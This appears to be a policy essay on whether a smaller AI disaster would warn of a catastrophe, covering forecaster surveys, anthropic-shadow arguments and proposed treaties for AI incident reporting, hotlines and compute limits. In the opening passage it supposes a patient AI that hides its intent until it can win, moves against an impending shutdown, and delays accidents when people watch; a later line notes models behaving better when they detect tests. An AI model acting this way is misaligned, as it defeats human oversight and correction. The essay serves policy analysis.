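The risk of catastrophe from a patient AI would stay near zero while the AI was too weak to win and then rise sharply, so a good safety record would be weak evidence that the following year would be safe. If the AI learned that governments were preparing to shut it down, it would have less reason to wait. This might turn a future catastrophe into a failed early attempt, or it might cause the catastrophe to happen sooner.

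### What forecasters expect

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, which included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the general public 35 per cent. If such an event occurs, both expert groups gave it an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies about a 31 per cent chance by then on the experts' estimate. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

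They gave much lower odds to a global catastrophe, which the survey defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

| Experts' median chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some forecasters explained that they expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a catastrophe became so large.

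The experts' figures for 2050 imply roughly 0.04 harmful events a year and, if progress is rapid, 0.002 catastrophes a year. In the constant-rate model, a warning would then come first about 95 per cent of the time. Assuming the same 30 per cent chance of an effective response, the probability of getting both would be about 0.28. Almost all of the remaining doubt is about what governments would do. This estimate is rough, because an accident that kills 50 people might offer no lessons about catastrophes, and a patient AI would again violate the model's assumption of a constant rate.

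Other forecasts are hard to compare with these. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They put the risk from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent. But the study's definition of catastrophe included any financial loss above $100 billion and "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which need not involve deaths. According to MIT Sloan, the 272 experts specialise in assessing AI risk, so they may be more worried than other researchers.

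Prediction markets have not been consistent either. In an older collection, *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, traders gave a 56 per cent chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55 per cent chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The first probability cannot be higher than the second, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Few people had traded on either question.

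The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave this an even chance of happening by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. But it shows that a government can restrict a powerful model quickly without waiting for mass deaths, at least when the restriction falls on foreigners.

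### Why every precedent was survivable

Every disaster in the historical record left survivors, because nobody would have been alive to record one that killed everyone. The record therefore cannot show that dangerous technologies always give a survivable warning first.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) goes further, arguing that people who estimate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes from past frequencies will systematically underestimate events that leave no observers. On this view, humanity's long survival is poor evidence that it was safe.

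Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence about the diet, because the researcher selected them for their age. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is evidence too, even though nobody could have observed the alternative.

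Suppose one theory puts the risk of human extinction at 1 per cent a decade and another puts it at 50 per cent. Humanity would have a 92 per cent chance of surviving eight decades under the first theory and a 0.4 per cent chance under the second. Surviving that long is more than 200 times as likely under the first theory, so it is strong evidence for that theory over the second. Thomas accepts that dangerous events will tend to look rarer than they are in worlds that survive. But survival is also evidence that such events are rare, and in Thomas's model the two effects cancel out.

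Thomas's argument does not carry over easily to AI, even though it makes the past look safer. Eighty years without a nuclear war are evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but very weak evidence about the risk from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Such an AI might also be able to notice that people were watching for a warning and delay an accident until it was too late to respond, which reactors and viruses could not do.

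## What could be prepared before an AI disaster

The negotiators who wrote the nuclear accident conventions in 1986 had an agency to host them, guidelines to copy from, and colleagues who had already argued over the details. AI has no full equivalent of any of these. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident. Countries also have no common way to report one, and no technical team is standing by to contain the damage.

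The nearest thing to an agency is the network of government institutes that test AI models, which has operated since November 2024. The institutes have expert staff, but their main job is to test and advise. In February 2026 Sam Altman said that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA for AI, according to the online journal Just Security. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge prefers a system centred on the United Nations.

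Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make the fullest case for preparing. They work with Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, and think a binding agreement on AI is close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They want "off-the-shelf" treaties drafted in advance, in separate parts that governments could adopt quickly. One of their examples is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million, and Britain reorganised its cyber defences. Few international rules followed, because no institution had the authority or a procedure ready. A treaty might not have helped much, since investigators blamed a group linked to North Korea.

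### A duty to report AI incidents

Of the proposals, a duty to notify other countries is the closest to a ready text, though no government has put forward a draft. The Future Society, a think tank, has proposed six pillars for handling AI incidents that cross borders, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed work on what to report. It lists eight criteria, such as whether AI caused the event and whether containing it requires other countries' help, and applies them to ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents required an international response, two required an alert, and three were discarded.

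National laws on incident reporting offer little to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most reporting rules name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Only two of the 45 Australian provisions in the August survey dealt with reporting serious incidents. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach the month after the survey.

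Gomez and colleagues also found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced models, mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a company must report the theft of a model only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property, and the company may never hear about that harm. The International Health Regulations are stricter and require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

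But a duty to report everything would overwhelm whoever received the reports. The World Internet Conference group counted more than 7,900 AI incidents in 2024, or about 22 a day, compared with roughly 400 in 2019. The rule sketched in the table therefore has a short list of triggers. It combines ideas from Gomez and colleagues, the health regulations, and proposals that the 1986 negotiators rejected.

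| Question | Nuclear convention of 1986 | Possible rule for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must a state report? | A release that may cross a border and could matter for safety there | A stolen advanced model, an AI acting outside its developer's control, serious AI help with a biological or chemical weapon, or an AI break-in abroad, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| Who reports? | The state where the accident happened | The company tells its government, which tells other states |
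| How soon? | "Forthwith" | 24 hours for the company and 24 more for the government, with details later |
| To which body? | The IAEA, and the states affected | A small secretariat, and the states affected |
| Who decides whether it counts? | The reporting state | The reporting state, but it must always report if it or the company has taken emergency measures |
| What if nobody reports? | No procedure to make a state explain | Anyone may send evidence to the secretariat, and the state must answer within 24 hours |
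| Are military systems covered? | Reactors yes, weapons voluntarily | Probably voluntary |

Under this rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach within two days of OpenAI discovering it, instead of about three months later. A threshold based on damage would not have covered the breach. California's law, for example, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

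A reporting rule would still leave gaps. A company that must report what it finds has a reason not to look, so the rule would also have to require monitoring and record-keeping. Some reports could help attackers, as the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December might have, so the first notice should be allowed to omit the method. The United States and China would do most of the reporting because most of the leading developers are there, whereas the 1986 duty fell on every country with a reactor.

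A list of events also misses harm that builds up gradually. Gomez and colleagues suggest assessing small incidents together when they have the same cause, as EU financial rules already do, and raising the alarm when a continuing harm becomes unusually frequent or severe.

An existing organisation could serve as the secretariat. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office could write procedures for AI incidents, and that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Neither step would need a treaty, though the United States, which objects to new global structures, would probably also object to a UN role.

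### Assistance, hotlines and investigators

Mutual assistance is much less developed, and nobody seems to have written an AI counterpart to the IAEA's 1984 guidelines. Foreign helpers bring people and equipment to a nuclear accident, but the most useful helper after an AI accident might be a foreign company that can switch off a model or hand over its records. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to invest in shutdown procedures and in ways to distribute software fixes. An assistance agreement could settle who may ask a company to cut off a model, and who pays if hospitals were relying on it. It wouldn't help much with a model that people have already downloaded, because no company can switch that off.

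Countries also need to know whom to contact domestically in an AI emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 covers AI security incidents, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a Chinese standards committee issued a guide for responding to them that September. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* notes that most AI developers and safety experts are unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system. They should meet its officials before a crisis occurs.

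Emergency channels between capitals are the furthest along, since Washington and Beijing agreed on one in September. The two sides could now exchange the names of duty officers, send test messages and agree on what the main terms mean. Kelly and colleagues think the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first crisis. Their institute is also working on CATALINK, a global communications system meant to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

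Shared methods of investigation would help with attribution, which was disputed for years after Bhopal and COVID-19. Gomez and colleagues cite international aviation rules, which require countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame. An AI version could require companies to keep records for a fixed period and open them to outside experts after an incident. Wilkinson and colleagues want to give the government testing institutes a formal role in crises. Britain's institute has already investigated one serious incident, but the investigation was easier than most because the incident happened during the institute's own test.

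### Agreeing when to stop

Several groups want governments to agree on red lines, things that AI must never do or that nobody may do with it. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for such an agreement by the end of 2026, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*. Governments have less than four weeks left, and no agreement is in sight. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) gives as examples bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or for mass surveillance. These bans would restrict how people use AI, but would not define when a company must stop training a model.

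A trigger for stopping would have to be something inspectors can observe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers during a test. In The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), experts treat red lines and incident monitoring as parts of one system, because incidents provide the evidence for setting and enforcing the lines. In the threshold experiments, players cooperated far more when they knew where the danger began. But negotiators can pick a number for a treaty without knowing where the danger begins, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

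### The most demanding draft

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a complete treaty to stop the race to superintelligence (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

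The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities beforehand. Developers could train without approval below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to disclose their code and data and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Larger training runs would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so leading models in 2025 already exceeded the limit.

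Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ in under three hours.

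Governments would start with the largest sites. They would monitor those with more than 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take about two years. Investigators would search for hidden chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity data and reports from whistleblowers.

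The draft also bans research into better training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 16 H100s would be as useful in three years as 432 are today, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. But research is harder to inspect than chips, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informers and intelligence agencies.

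The United States and China would run the system together at first, each with a veto. A country could leave after a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its larger groups of chips. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military strikes against a country that kept developing superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues accept that political support for this does not exist, so they also sketch a route in six stages:

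1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They put the full agreement into force.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it with safeguards in place.

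The September channel belongs to stage two, though the two governments have not made the promise on cyberattacks in stage one.

The authors admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. It could also give governments tools for repression. But they argue that a race could end with one to ten people controlling the most powerful technology in history. They warned that the plan might become inadequate if governments delayed, and AI has advanced a great deal in the year since.

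Inspections may be the largest obstacle. The draft asks countries to give outsiders access to their companies' models and training, and to restrain their own industries by treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept that access and the United States has no incentive to agree to that restraint.

### Which of these have shocks delivered?

After past shocks, countries have agreed to undemanding measures that could be adopted on their own. The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline, Chernobyl to a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents and an agreement on assistance, and SARS to stronger rules on reporting outbreaks. Shared investigation has a weaker record. After COVID-19, China withheld data that investigators had asked for, and no new rule has forced it to release them.

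Countries have also accepted limits on valuable activities after shocks, but without foreign inspectors. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The Montreal Protocol and Basel III cut into profits, but neither limited a technology that rival countries thought could decide which of them was stronger.

Scher and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted inspection before. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on hundreds of on-site visits in the 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles. But that treaty took nine years of intermittent talks, and Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors in 1991 after losing a war. None of the shocks compared earlier quickly led rivals to let each other inspect a technology they were competing over, so the MIRI draft would require something new.

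An AI disaster might frighten leaders more than earlier shocks did, especially if they believed the next one could kill them. Even then, they would need verification methods that already worked. Testing them takes years and could begin without any agreement on limits.

### Preparing for the wrong disaster

A text prepared in advance may not fit the disaster that happens, just as the rules on terrorist financing only partly fit the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Open Forum writer expects a similar mismatch with AI, because officials would probably use their plans for cyberattacks. If an AI coached someone through making a biological weapon, those plans would bring in the wrong people, because nobody would have broken into a computer.

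One remedy is for governments to agree first on a framework convention, a treaty with loose duties that later protocols make specific. Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine such conventions in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, and the discussion paper *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes one for AI, with protocols on the most urgent problems. The ozone treaties worked this way, but governments can also sign the convention and never agree on a protocol with any force. Reporting, record-keeping and contact lists carry less of this risk, because almost any AI disaster would require them.

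A more serious objection is that planning for a crisis makes it easier to do nothing until one arrives. Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now for this reason. Scher and colleagues add that limits on training must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, since controlling an existing one would require much more intrusive measures. Chatham House proposes drafting a treaty now and leaving the disputes over enforcement until governments are ready to bring it into force. That would save time later, but the dispute over pathogen samples shows how long a postponed question can hold up an agreement.

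### Is it wrong to hope for a warning?

Some people who fear extinction find themselves hoping for a smaller disaster first, and the arithmetic can look compelling. If a disaster that killed 10,000 people lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average, given a world population of 8 billion.

But the victims would not have agreed to the exchange, and nobody knows whether it would work. Disasters often lead to no reform or to the wrong one, and an AI disaster could speed up a race. The same calculation would seem to justify causing the disaster, which nearly everyone rejects. Wilkinson and colleagues say they do not consider crises desirable.

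People who expect a warning can prepare for it while still trying to prevent it, but people who hope for one have a reason to leave a small danger alone or to exaggerate an accident. If people hope for anything, it should be a near miss that hurts nobody. Reporting rules that cover near misses would make governments more likely to learn from one.

These preparations would be useful even without a disaster. Governments could use a reporting duty for incidents like the Medicare breach, and Washington and Beijing could use their channel to clear up a false alarm.
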